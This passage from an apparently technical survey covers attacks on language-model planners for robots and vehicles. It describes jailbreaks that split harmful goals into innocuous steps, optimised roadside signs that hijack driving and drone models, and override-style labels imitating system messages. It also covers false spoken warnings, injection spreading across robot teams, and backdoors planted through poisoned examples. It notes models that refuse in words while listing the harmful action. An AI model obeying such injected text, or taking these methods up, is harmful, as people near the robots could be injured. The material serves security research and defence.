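Many planners produce two outputs at once, a reply for the user and a list of actions for the robot. Zhang and colleagues found that the two can disagree. In one example, GPT-3.5-turbo responded to a request to attack a person by apologizing in the reply field but listing the attack in the action field. In their notation, the reply is safe ($\mathbb{S}_{\mathcal{L}}=1$) and the action is unsafe ($\mathbb{S}_{\mathcal{A}}=0$).

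This can happen with a plain request. When a model only apologized and returned no actions, the researchers added an instruction about the format of the answer, which made the mismatch more common. They suggest that safety training contains mostly ordinary language and few examples of commands, and that models understand sentences better than function calls.

*BadRobot* has two other methods, role play adapted to the robot's system prompt and rewording the request to describe the movement without naming the harm. The table gives the percentage of requests that led to the harmful action, averaged over the seven categories.

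| Model | Plain request | Role play | Refusal in words only | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39 | 88 | 75 | 79 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 25 | 83 | 66 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 45 | 54 | 49 |
| Yi-Vision | 49 | 79 | 65 | 74 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24 | 40 | 36 | 58 |

Role play was the most effective of the three methods against GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, but the least effective against GPT-4o, the newest OpenAI model tested.

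On real robot arms with GPT-4-turbo as the planner, the attacks succeeded 69% of the time on average, against 23% for plain requests. Each attack was tested 35 times. Someone investigating an incident could find a recording of the robot refusing aloud to do something that it then did anyway.

### Plans the robot can carry out

RoboPAIR's syntax checker confirms that a function exists, but not that the steps of a plan make sense together. A plan that calls only real functions can still tell a one-armed robot to pick up a second object while its gripper is full. In their survey, Huang and colleagues call this the difference between syntactic and logical executability, and name POEX as the attack that addresses the latter.

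In *POEX*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a set of 150 harmful and 150 harmless tasks for a simulated robot arm and tested 20 language models on them. Chatbot jailbreaks transferred poorly, as they had in *BadRobot*. Some triggered the models' safety mechanisms, and others produced plans with logical errors.

Their own attack adds a short run of extra words to a harmful request. To choose the words, the software compares the internal state of the safety-trained model, $h_{\text{aligned}}$, with that of a model that has no such training, $h_{\text{unaligned}}$, and minimises

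$$-\cos(h_{\text{aligned}},\ h_{\text{unaligned}})$$

The cosine is 1 when the two states point in the same direction, so minimising this quantity pushes the safety-trained model towards the state in which it would comply. Lu and colleagues say that this also makes invented functions less likely. The calculation requires access to a model's weights, but words found using an open model also worked on models whose weights the attacker could not see. The software uses only English words so that a speech recogniser can transcribe them.

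Four language-model agents then judge each result in turn, checking whether the robot's model accepted the request and whether the plan is harmful, logical and concise. Across three open models, the robots' planners accepted 70% of the harmful instructions on average, and 60% were carried out successfully.

Because of that gap, it matters what a reported success rate counts. *BadRobot* counts harmful actions, Dolphins' score counts written plans, and other studies count any answer that is not a refusal. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, uses executability to decide which attacks matter physically. By that standard, an attack that gets past every refusal still fails if the robot arm can't follow the resulting plan.

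### Harmless-sounding steps that add up to harm

The most recent attack of this kind is Blindfold, described in *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It breaks a harmful goal into ordinary movements that each look harmless alone, then sends those to the robot, rather than hiding the request in a story or adding odd words to it. It exploits a weakness of language models, which are better at judging what a sentence means than at predicting the physical effects of a series of movements.

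The attacker has to see the room beforehand and gets a single attempt at the robot. Everything else happens offline on an open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, whose safeguards the attacker has already defeated. This model turns the goal into a plan $\pi$ made of actions the robot supports. It then finds the step that carries most of the harm:

$$k=\arg\max_{t}\,\left[F(\pi)-F(\pi_{-t})\right]$$

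$F$ is a harm score from one to five that the attacker's model assigns, and $\pi_{-t}$ is the plan without step $t$. The software surrounds step $k$ with harmless activity so that the plan reads like a household chore. Finally, a rule-based program checks whether the robot could perform each step. For instance, the gripper must be empty before the robot picks something up. Any failure goes back to the planner for correction.

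The researchers tested this with 187 harmful instructions in a household simulator, while a prompt-based safeguard checked the planner's input. They report the share of instructions that got past the safeguard and the share of those that the robot then completed. The last column for each model multiplies the two, giving the share of all instructions that ended in the intended harm.

| Version of the attack | GPT-4o: accepted | completed | harm overall | Phi-4: accepted | completed | harm overall |
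|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 27.4% | 26.4% | 7.2% | 29.7% | 12.2% | 3.6% |
| Without the rule-based check | 88.4% | 41.9% | 37.0% | 95.9% | 19.3% | 18.5% |
| Without the harmless extra steps | 59.8% | 80.1% | 47.9% | 61.0% | 49.2% | 30.0% |
| Full attack | 93.2% | 77.6% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 46.0% |

The extra steps mainly help the plan get past the safeguard, while the rule-based check mainly helps the robot complete it. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter open model, accepted slightly more plans than GPT-4o but completed far fewer, so the more capable planner was more dangerous once the attack got through. The completion rates are less certain than they appear in the table, because the researchers elsewhere report a range of 60.3% to 74.5% for all eight models tested, and both completion rates for the full attack fall outside it.

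In tests on a real arm, the model accepted 18 of 20 harmful instructions and the arm completed 12. The arm's safe mode, which limits speed, acceleration and joint angles, was on throughout. The researchers used a toy in place of a person and water in place of a toxic liquid, and told the model that both were real. They also supplied the objects' coordinates, so vision errors did not lower the score as they would in an ordinary room.

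Blindfold scored well above *BadRobot* and POEX in this test, but the set-up favoured it. Only one attempt was allowed, so POEX had to use words optimised for a different model. The newest of the eight models dates from early 2025.

### Results on models from late 2025 and 2026

Newer models refuse plain harmful requests more reliably. Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJailBench*, paired each of 590 images of robot and driving scenes with one harmful and one harmless instruction. With no attack applied, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 98.3% of the harmful instructions, GPT-5.4 Nano 96.2%, GPT-5.4 Mini 96.0% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 93.7%. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, which Google built for robots, rejected 88.4%. All five still accepted at least 94.9% of the harmless instructions.

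The harmful instructions were easy to recognise, however. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote the instructions for 500 of the images, and was told to make the harmful one for each image unmistakably malicious. The rates therefore provide little evidence about instructions whose danger depends on the scene.

The researchers then ran four attacks on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, which is from the same family as the reasoning model on the Mercedes-Benz production lines. The attacks' success varied widely across the six sets of images. The last column below combines the sets, weighted by size.

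| Attack | Lowest set | Highest set | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording, from *BadRobot* | 29% | 99% | 75% |
| RoboPAIR | 17% | 81% | 56% |
| Role play, from *BadRobot* | 1% | 47% | 22% |
| Refusal in words only, from *BadRobot* | 1% | 30% | 9% |

On the driving images, rewording succeeded 98% of the time and RoboPAIR 70%, while the other two attacks succeeded 1% of the time each.

Role play was the strongest method against GPT-4-turbo in 2024 but now fails in most cases, while rewording works at least as well as it did then. The models and tests differ, so better training may not be the only reason for the drop. This is what one would expect if developers had taught models to recognise the usual disguises but had made less progress on teaching them to recognise what a movement will cause.

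The model in this test could answer only "okay" or "deny". No robot moved, and nobody checked whether an accepted request would have produced a workable plan, so RoboPAIR's 56% here is not comparable with its 35 out of 35 on the Go2. The format also puts the last attack in the table at a disadvantage, because that attack relies on a model that gives a reply and an action separately. Its 9% success rate is below the 11.6% of harmful instructions that the same model accepted when asked directly.

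### Models that output only movement

Every test described so far used a model that can answer in words. A vision-language-action model such as OpenVLA outputs movements instead. It divides each movement value into 256 ranges and treats each range as a token, the unit of text that a language model produces. The control software converts these tokens into a movement, and none of them stands for a refusal. If a robot arm stays still, the model may have refused the request or failed to understand it.

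An attacker can still change the request. *AttackVLA* describes earlier work that inserts optimised tokens into the user's instruction to cause specific wrong movements. Like a jailbreak, this replaces $u$ with $u'$, and it can satisfy both halves of the condition at the start of this section. But the model was doing something else before the attack, not refusing those movements, so the attack is better described as a manipulated input.

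*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses altered images to make the model ignore its instructions and stop moving. The attack succeeded 76.2% of the time on average across three models, and a single image worked with many different instructions. Stopping is the closest thing these models have to a refusal, but here it is the attacker's goal. A robot that freezes mid-task can also be dangerous, for instance if it is holding something heavy over a person.

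The term "jailbreak" keeps its usual meaning in layered designs, where a planner that answers in words passes instructions to a lower model that controls movement. The planner can refuse a request, so an attacker has to overcome that refusal. The lower model carries out any instruction it receives from the planner. If a user can instruct the lower model directly, the planner's refusals give no protection.

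The Blindfold researchers leave testing vision-language-action models to future work, but they expect these models to share the weakness they found because the models still rely on language models for reasoning. Such tests would have to start with plain harmful requests, since it is unclear how much of a language model's refusal training survives fine-tuning to produce movements.

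## Prompt injection through signs and other text in the scene

A jailbreak needs a request, and most people near a robot have no way to make one that it will treat as its user's. They can put writing where its camera will see it. The user's request $u$ stays as it was, and the attacker's text arrives in the altered observation $o'$:

$$p_\theta(a^* \mid s,u,o,k) \approx 0 \quad\text{and}\quad p_\theta(a^* \mid s,u,o',k) \gg 0$$

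Prompt injection through signs works because a vision-language model receives the words on a sign in the same form as the user's request, with nothing to show who is entitled to give orders. A planner that works from written descriptions has the same problem if its perception software copies the words on a sign into the description.

A sign can mislead a model that treats the text as evidence about the scene, even if the model does not mistake the attacker for its user. In one test by Burbano and colleagues, GPT-4o had to choose a roof for a drone's emergency landing. Without a sign, it chose the uncluttered roof. When the researchers put a sign on the cluttered roof, it chose that one, and its explanation was that this roof had a clear indication of safety while the other had none. In another test, with a small robot car, the model's output acknowledged that driving forward could cause a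 collision, but the model still ordered the car forward because a sign suggested that this was safe.

### Text that a car is supposed to obey

The builder of a robot arm could tell the model to ignore all writing, but a car must obey stop signs, detour boards and road-closed notices, even when they conflict with the passenger's request. These signs are instructions from people other than the passenger, and they differ from prompt injection only in that the people who put them up have the authority to give those instructions.

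A sign's authority to direct drivers comes from traffic law, and its words do not prove that it has that authority. Shape, colour and position are better clues, but anyone can copy them. A map can confirm a permanent stop sign, but it is little help with a temporary notice, which is there because something has changed since the map was made.

Burbano and colleagues reject two simple defences for open roads. Accepting instructions only from authenticated people works for a closed group, such as a household, but not for strangers in a street or a disaster zone. Switching off the model's ability to read would make it miss legitimate instructions. They point to online videos of self-driving cars struggling with flaggers, the workers who direct traffic around roadworks.

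The researchers conclude that the machine must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and mission. GPT-4o failed to do this in one of their examples. It recommended stopping when a genuine stop sign was in view, but recommended turning left after they attached a second sign to a nearby road structure.

The same uncertainty exists indoors. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot that is carrying medicine to one nurse station when it passes a printed notice redirecting deliveries to another. The notice could be genuine, malicious or out of date. A physical safety check would allow the new route because it involves no collision or excessive speed. A hospital can at least fix the destination in advance and refuse later changes. A carmaker can do the same, but it can't fix every stop and detour in advance.

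### How CHAI designs a sign

Burbano and colleagues call their attack CHAI (command hijacking against embodied AI). The attacker knows the system prompt and can test signs on the model beforehand. They then show the camera a poster or screen, which they can remove afterwards.

Holding up an order often fails, as it did with DriveLM until the researchers changed the sign's colours. CHAI therefore searches for wording and appearance together. Let $f$ be the model, $p$ its text prompt, and $I_1,\dots,I_n$ sample pictures of the kind of scene the machine will see. The function $g(I_i;w,c)$ draws a sign with wording $w$ and colours $c$ into picture $I_i$, and $y_i$ is the answer the attacker wants. The search looks for

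$$\max_{w,\,c}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[f\big(p,\ g(I_i;w,c)\big)=y_i\right]$$

The term in the sum equals 1 when the model gives the wanted answer and 0 otherwise, so the best sign is the one that works on the most pictures. There are too many possible messages to try them all, so the search has two stages:

1. GPT-4 proposes short phrases. Software draws each phrase into the sample pictures in plain high-contrast colours, and the target model's answers go back to GPT-4 to guide its next proposal. The researchers limited the list to ten phrases.
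2. A statistical search then chooses a phrase and its colours together. It starts by treating all combinations as equally promising, tries a batch, gives more weight to combinations like the best ones, and repeats.

Neither stage uses the model's weights. The researchers also tried a version that did, on an open model, and it performed about the same.

The tests covered three tasks. In the landing task, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one that carried the sign. In the second, CloudTrack, a drone system that finds and follows a described object, had to decide whether a car was a particular police vehicle. The third used DriveLM, which takes six camera pictures as input and picks an action such as braking or turning. The target models, both from 2024, were GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

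For comparison, Burbano and colleagues ran SceneTAP, an earlier method in which a vision-language model chooses a message and its position for one particular picture. They adapted SceneTAP's published code to their own tasks, so its scores below do not come from its developers. The table shows the percentage of pictures on which the attacked model gave the answer the attacker wanted, first for the pictures used to design the CHAI signs and then for new ones.

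| Task | Model | No attack | SceneTAP | CHAI | New pictures, no attack | New pictures, CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0.00 | 6.25 | 72.75 | 0.00 | 71.38 |
| Landing | InternVL | 15.50 | 26.50 | 66.43 | 21.88 | 52.22 |
| CloudTrack | GPT-4o | 0.00 | 77.00 | 92.00 | 0.00 | 91.00 |
| CloudTrack | InternVL | 14.50 | 42.50 | 92.50 | 15.00 | 66.50 |
| DriveLM | GPT-4o | 6.22 | 55.67 | 81.78 | 2.08 | 81.92 |
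| DriveLM | InternVL | 29.41 | 47.67 | 54.74 | 33.08 | 51.25 |

SceneTAP has no score on new images because it designs a separate sign for each image. The CHAI paper's introduction gives its best result on CloudTrack as 95.5%, but its results tables contain nothing above 92.5%.

On GPT-4o the signs worked as well on new pictures as on the old ones, so an attacker would not need to know exactly what the camera will record. The InternVL results are weaker than they look, mainly because InternVL drove badly without an attack. On new driving pictures, it gave the dangerous answer 33.08% of the time with no sign present. The sign raised this by 18 points, and the reported margins are about 15 points either way on both figures. The researchers think the two models differed because GPT-4o reads better, so in this case the more capable model was easier to attack.

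The DriveLM scores also depend on an unusual baseline. The researchers ran the agent eleven times on each unaltered picture and treated its most common answer as normal behaviour, rather than deciding the correct action themselves. For the other two tasks, they labelled the pictures by hand. The datasets contain a little over a hundred pictures in total.

Signs tailored to one picture worked better on that picture but transferred poorly to others. In the landing task with GPT-4o, they succeeded 84.35% of the time on the pictures they were made for and 48.44% on new ones.

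In simulation, the drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign. When the other roof, which was covered in debris, had a sign on it, the drone landed there in 92% of runs, even though the height, angle and lighting changed during the approach.

### The test on a physical car

The researchers then printed their signs and tested them on a small robotic car. They parked a second vehicle directly in front of it, so the right command was to stop, and put the sign either on that vehicle or beside the route. GPT-4o ordered the car forward 4.28% of the time with no sign, 87.76% with the sign on the vehicle ahead and 92.50% with the sign beside the route. The rates for InternVL were 17.40%, 54.29% and 42.14%.

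These figures come from photographs taken under different lighting and from different positions, so they measure the commands the model issued. They show that the attack still works when the sign is printed on paper and photographed by a real camera in poor light. They are weaker evidence about a full-sized car at speed, which would have only a few seconds to read a sign and would probably have other systems that detect the obstacle. Other researchers have since tested newer models, but none of their studies described below used both a printed sign and a physical vehicle.

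### How signs differ from adversarial patches

Before vision-language models, most physical attacks on machine vision exploited misperception. An adversarial patch is a pattern of pixels, usually meaningless to a person, that an attacker computes to make the model see something that isn't there or miss something that is. Burbano and colleagues cite earlier work in which dirt-like patterns on a road misled lane-keeping software. Unlike these attacks, a CHAI sign relies on the model reading it correctly.

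Translating a sign's text is one way to tell prompt injection from an adversarial pixel pattern, because a pixel pattern cannot be translated. The researchers got GPT-4o to make the same wrong turn with a message in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English, though they give only one example of each. A sign in a language that bystanders do not read is also less likely to attract attention.

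They also built a patch attack for the landing task, using LLaVA, an open model whose weights they could see. A patch that covered 5.5% of the picture, enough to hide most of the roof, raised the success rate from 0% to 10%. One that covered 64% raised it to 40%. These results can't be compared directly with the sign tests, which used a different model, but they do show how much of the view this kind of patch had to cover.

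A sign's colours matter as well as its words, so the line between the two is less clear than the definitions suggest. When the researchers tested words and colours separately in the landing task on GPT-4o, signs with optimised colours but poorly chosen words succeeded 6.30% of the time, and signs with well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 25.50% of the time. Signs with both succeeded 72.75% of the time. Wording mattered more than colour on every task, but on this one most of the final success rate depended on optimising the colours too.

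The CloudTrack attack is a different kind of borderline case. The text on the decoy car named the police department that the drone was looking for, and GPT-4o accepted the label even though the car was an ordinary black sports car. Because the text was a false statement rather than a command, it fits the definition of prompt injection only loosely. But it reaches the model in the same way as an injected command, and a filter for commands would miss it.

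### Text injection on newer models

Two studies from 2026 include newer models, in simpler settings. In Dorzhiev's *RIPA* (2026), a simulated wheeled robot read a label that told it to go to one zone, and the attacker added an order to go to another. *RIPA* tested three versions of the altered label, each 100 times on each of five models. The first told the model to disregard its earlier instructions, the second imitated a system message on a new line, and the third imitated the markers that separate instructions from other text in a chat model's input.

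Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Gemma 3n (about 4 billion) obeyed all three versions every time. Llama 3 (8 billion) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) never obeyed the first version and always obeyed the other two. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest of the five, obeyed the three versions 99%, 93% and 61% of the time, respectively. Dorzhiev suggests, without testing the idea, that training taught some models to recognise phrases typical of an attack but not to distrust the source.

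This robot already took its instructions from labels, so the injected text had no separate user request to override. That makes it an easier target than a car with a passenger's destination in its input.

Five runs were too few to measure how often DeepSeek-V4-Flash obeys that version. It obeyed in all five, but in only 61% of a larger sample. Even the 61% understates how often it obeys, because 15% of the runs timed out and Dorzhiev counted these as failed attacks.

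Chepuri and Srivastava tested changes to an authorised mission, such as a different destination or object to carry. With fixed messages, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 11 of 60 and Qwen2.5 7B followed 50 of 60. When a second copy of each model rewrote the messages in response to the target's answers, Claude followed 12 and Qwen followed 36. The type of change mattered as much as the model. Claude accepted a swapped object in all ten trials with the fixed message, but never accepted a changed destination. In 40 trials, neither model used a capability that the mission had not authorised.

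These rates vary widely, and neither study used the largest current models. The results suggest that some newer models resist injected orders much better than others, and that resisting one wording is poor evidence that a model will resist another.

### Robots that share one prompt

A sign that one robot sees can also change what another robot does. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (August 2026), Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi attacked LLaMAR, a system in which one set of language-model modules controls a whole team of robots. They ran LLaMAR on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, in a simulated kitchen.

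The researchers compared two channels. In the direct channel, the attacker adds text to the team's task instruction, for instance by breaking into the queue that delivers tasks. In the indirect channel, the robots observe the text in their surroundings, such as on a notice on a counter. LLaMAR cannot read text in pictures, so the researchers added the words directly to the list of observations. They describe their rates as upper bounds because a real camera would misread or miss some notices.

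The first experiments used one robot, whose task was to put three foods in the fridge. One attack aimed to make it break two objects. The other aimed to make it complete four steps in order, ending with a knife inside a closed microwave. Each cell in the table gives the average percentage of harmful steps the robot completed over five runs.

| How the text presented itself | Break two objects: notice | Break two objects: task instruction | Knife: notice | Knife: task instruction |
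|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare order | 20 | 50 | not tested | not tested |
| Override from an authority | 50 | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| Warning about the objects | 70 | 60 | 15 | 40 |
| False report that changes the task | 20 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Imitation of the robot's own commands | 70 | 60 | 5 | 60 |

A notice worked about as well as a changed task instruction for the short attack if it gave a reason or claimed authority, but it did much worse for the longer attack. Nagaraja and colleagues say this is because only the module that picks the next action reads the observations, so the planning module keeps producing legitimate steps. But in a later experiment in the same study, the planning module did turn injected observations into harmful subtasks, which casts doubt on this explanation.

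The false report about the task rarely led the robot to take the harmful action, but the robot put nothing in the fridge in any of the ten runs that used it. When one of the objects to be broken was a mug that the robot had been told to put away, the robot broke the mug first in 19 of 20 runs, so it could no longer finish the job even if it resumed it.

With two robots, the researchers put the warning only into the observations of the robot listed first. The second robot, which had not seen the warning, carried out harmful actions in all five runs, and in three of five when they repeated the test later in the study. Putting the warning into only the second robot's observations never affected the first. With three robots, injecting the first affected each of the other two in three of five runs, and injecting the last affected neither of the others.

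The effect spreads between robots because one call to the model contains every robot's observations and decides every robot's action. It spreads in only one direction, so the order of the entries evidently matters, but the study does not show why. The researchers say the model has already chosen the first robot's action before it encounters text attached to the second. That cannot be quite right, since a language model receives its whole input before it writes anything.

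Giving each robot its own call stopped the spread in all five runs, although the robot with the injected observations still obeyed them. The researchers then wrote a message that presented the harmful action as protecting the food the second robot was handling. The message reached that robot through the team's shared memory and led to a harmful action in one of five runs. Because the researchers tested only one model in a few runs, the overall pattern is more informative than the exact percentages.

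### Spoken instructions and false warnings

A robot that takes spoken commands is vulnerable in the same way as one that reads text, because speech-recognition software turns everything the microphone picks up into text. Dorzhiev converted the three injected orders into synthetic speech and transcribed them with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash obeyed two of them in all 30 runs and the third in 29, with one timeout. The transcription of the third garbled nearly all of its wording, including the imitation markers, but the order was still understandable.

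Whisper transcribed each recording once, and all 30 runs used that transcript. The experiment therefore shows how the model responds to a transcript, not how often the attack would work across a noisy room.

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, studied attacks with a simpler aim, to keep the robot from working. The attacker says something that sounds like an ordinary safety warning, and the robot stops if it heeds the warning. The attacker does not have to get past a refusal or know anything about the model. The researchers played no audio, but inserted the warnings as transcript text into the input of a simulated home robot, which also received a picture of the room and a household task.

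Direct orders to stop worked better than descriptions of a hazard. Warnings also worked less well when the camera image could contradict them. Pooled over all models and defences, a warning about a fault inside the motor stopped the robot in 10.9% of trials, while one about a spill on the floor did so in 2.4%. Models from Chinese companies responded most strongly to Chinese commands, and models from American companies to English ones.

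Several different warnings together were far more effective than one warning repeated. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot stopped, using the six most effective phrases.

| Warnings in the transcript | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 Nano | InternVL3.5 38B | Qwen3-VL 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.2 | 64.6 | 38.3 | 70.0 |
| The same one three times | 80.0 | 59.4 | 29.2 | 43.3 |
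| Two different | 77.5 | 96.7 | 65.8 | 90.0 |
| Three different | 98.3 | 95.6 | 79.2 | 90.0 |

Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency. That would be sensible if the warnings came from separate sensors, but they came from one attacker. The paper's introduction attributes the 98.3% figure to multi-turn conversations, but the results show that it came from three warnings at a single decision. In the multi-turn test, the highest rate of full stops was 87.0%, for Qwen3-VL.

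The researchers describe the attack as turning safety training against the robot, but the models' general tendency to follow instructions seems to be enough for it to work. In their control experiment, the warnings worked 14.5% of the time on a version of Qwen3-VL whose weights developers had edited to remove the effect of safety training, and 13.8% of the time on the original.

Robots at work can't solve the problem by ignoring audio, just as cars can't solve it by ignoring signs. When the researchers' system prompt told the four models to treat all audio as unreliable, each model's response rate to genuine hazards fell below 7%. Under that prompt, Qwen3-VL stopped in only 10% of attacked trials, but in 88% it acknowledged the warning instead of continuing its task. Even without an attack, about two-thirds of its responses under the same prompt failed to advance the task.

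False warnings need no optimisation and little equipment, so they are probably the easiest of these attacks to try outside a laboratory. However, none of the five studies discussed here documents an injection attack, by sign or by sound, on a robot or car in ordinary use. Burbano and colleagues mention videos of self-driving cars, but those cars were struggling with genuine instructions.

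## Attacks that fit two classes, and how authors use the terms

A stranger could hold up a sign whose wording gets past a driving model's refusals. This is prompt injection because the words arrive through the camera, and a jailbreak because they defeat a safeguard. An attack can fit both classes because the terms describe different parts of it. "Prompt injection" refers to the route by which text reaches the model, "jailbreak" to the safeguard the attack defeats, and "backdoor" to the place where harmful behaviour stays inactive until a trigger appears. Authors also define the terms differently, so two papers can give the same attack different names.

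### Published definitions

Willison (2024), a software developer, complained in a March blog post that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant "jailbreaking". He calls an attack prompt injection only if trusted and untrusted text are joined. The glossary of Real Python, a programming site, uses the same test. The attacker exploits the way untrusted input is joined with a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer, and the model reads the input as instructions. A jailbreak doesn't need this, so someone who persuades a chatbot with no designer's prompt to explain how to build a bomb has still jailbroken it.

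Willison's test is most useful to designers because it traces the problem to the software that joins trusted and untrusted text. Better refusals would not solve the problem, because an injected order may be one that a model should not refuse on principle, such as taking medicine to a different ward.

On a robot, however, the software joins the text in every control cycle, so a passenger's reworded request meets the test as easily as a stranger's sign does. It then matters whose rule the attack breaks. A passenger who talks the model into running a red light defeats a refusal that its developers trained into the weights $\theta$, while one who talks it into leaving the operator's permitted area defeats a rule in the system prompt $s$. The working definitions given earlier don't cover the second attack, because the passenger is not an outsider and the model had no trained refusal to defeat.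 Security bodies usually call it direct prompt injection.

One of those bodies is the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists of software risks many auditors use as a baseline. It has changed its definition of prompt injection twice. In the 2023 list, OWASP's *LLM01* gives jailbreaking as another name for direct prompt injection, in which a malicious user overwrites or reveals the system prompt. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* broadens the definition to any case where user prompts alter the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. It treats jailbreaking as one form of injection, in which the model disregards its safety protocols entirely.

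OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for AI agents, jailbreaking is now a subset of direct injection, where the input comes from the user or someone with the same access. Indirect injection uses material from an outside source that the user "neither wrote nor saw". Taken literally, this would exclude a roadside sign that the passenger can read, so the definition fits web pages better than objects on the road.

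The broad definition of "prompt injection" helps a team that wants to test every input, since the 2026 entry also includes images, audio and stored memory. It is less useful to an investigator because, under the 2025 wording, the term does not indicate whether a user or a stranger was responsible, or even whether anyone meant harm.

Classification can also affect statistics. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked injection first for the third year in a row. Respan reports that injection would have fallen out of the top ten if the ranking had used only the number of recorded incidents. The ranking project's leaders think the count is low because companies defend heavily against injection. The count must also depend on how the people sorting the incidents classified jailbreaks and poisoned databases.

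MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, has separate entries for prompt injection and jailbreaking. A summary hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes jailbreaking as a prompt injection used to make a model ignore its guardrails. The entries overlap, but an analyst can record both for one incident. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* similarly treats the two techniques as distinct, though each can help an attacker carry out the other.

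*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. For generative models, it separates supply-chain attacks (including poisoned data and poisoned models), direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection. Its index lists an attack under each type of harm it can cause. Prompt injection and indirect prompt injection both appear under availability, integrity and privacy, but only prompt injection appears under misuse. This makes sense if misuse is something that users do, as in a typical jailbreak.

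The table applies these definitions to two simple attacks.

| Source | A passenger rewords a harmful request | A stranger holds up a sign with an order | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Designing software that joins text |
| OWASP, 2023 | Direct prompt injection, also called jailbreaking | Indirect prompt injection | Checking every input |
| OWASP, 2026 | Jailbreak, a subset of direct injection | Indirect prompt injection | Checking every input |
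| MITRE ATLAS | Jailbreak, carried out through injection | Indirect prompt injection | Recording each technique in an incident |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Direct prompting attack | Indirect prompt injection | Placing an attack by stage, access and goal |

All of them classify the stranger's sign as prompt injection. They disagree only about the passenger, so a paper that uses the word "injection" without "indirect" may mean either attack.

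### Where robot researchers mix the terms

The January 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues divides attacks on robots into jailbreaks, backdoors and prompt injection. But its backdoor section lists "prompt injection via in-context learning" as one of three ways to plant a backdoor. In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from worked examples in its input. The prompt injection section also lists jailbreaking as a possible goal of the attacker.

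Part of the confusion comes from the word "injection". Huang and colleagues also use it for inserting a backdoor, and call the three ways of doing so "injection mechanisms". Jiao and colleagues use it similarly. Their "word injection" adds a trigger word to the planner's prompt, but the word contains no instruction and has no effect on a clean model, so it is not what most security researchers mean by prompt injection.

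Huang and colleagues define backdoors and prompt injection very broadly. They define a backdoor as a hidden trigger that makes a *system* behave maliciously under certain conditions, so it need not involve the model's weights. They define prompt injection as malicious input that makes the model deviate from its intended objectives, which lets them include blurred and noisy camera images, rotated pictures, objects added digitally to a scene and false lidar readings.

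Grouping these with hostile text makes it harder to choose a fix. Better vision, or a second sensor to compare with the first, would help against a blurred image but not much against a sign that the model reads correctly. Blurring the picture might even protect the car by making the sign unreadable.

The same section covers the interception of traffic between a robot and a model in the cloud. The survey calls an attack that edits the outgoing sensor data or requests indirect prompt injection. This fits the usual meaning if the edit adds an instruction, but the attacker needs a position on the network and does not have to put anything in a camera's view. If the attacker instead replaces the model's reply, no prompt has changed.

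Burbano and colleagues describe their sign attack as both an indirect prompt injection and a cross-modal jailbreak, meaning a jailbreak in which a picture gets past safeguards trained mainly on text. The prompt injection label fits all of their tests, but a jailbreak requires the model to have refused something. DriveLM's decision to stop for pedestrians and the choice of the uncluttered roof for a drone were sound decisions rather than refusals. The jailbreak label would fit a sign that gave an order the model rejected in plain words but accepted after rewording.

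### Examples that make a model write faulty code

Many robots run programs that a language model has written. The Contextual Backdoor Attack, which Huang and colleagues describe in their survey, targets this code generation. The attacker poisons a few of the worked examples in the model's prompt and refines them over repeated rounds with a game-theoretic method. The model's weights do not change.

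The attack uses two triggers. A word in the user's instruction leads the model to write a program with a hidden fault, and an object in the camera's view activates the fault when the program runs. In one example, the user gives the car an ordinary instruction to stop at a certain place, a dog comes into view, and the car accelerates. Neither trigger is enough by itself. Let $d'$ be the poisoned examples, $t_1$ the word, $t_2$ the object and $c$ the program:

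$$c \sim p_\theta(c \mid s,\ u \oplus t_1,\ d'), \qquad a = c(o \oplus t_2)$$

The attacker changes the examples, and the triggers arrive through the request and the scene. Huang and colleagues class this as a backdoor, with good reason, because the program the model writes behaves normally until the object appears. But the fault is in the program, so inspecting the model's weights would reveal nothing wrong, and replacing the model would not repair a program it had already written.

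Who the attacker is depends on where the examples came from. If a developer copied them from a public collection, the attacker is whoever published them and the developer is the victim, which resembles a supply-chain attack. If the software fetches them from a database, they belong to $k$, and the attack looks more like prompt injection. If a user types them in, the user is the attacker.

The same naming question applies to BadChain, the earlier attack with malicious examples that performed poorly against fine-tuned driving models, and to attacks that plant the behaviour in the system prompt, such as *Silent Sabotage* and the later version of TrojanRobot. The system prompt attacks change $s$, which normally requires operator-level access. In all of these attacks a trigger activates the behaviour, as in a backdoor, but deleting the planted text from the model's input removes the behaviour.

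### Poisoned weights and a database entry

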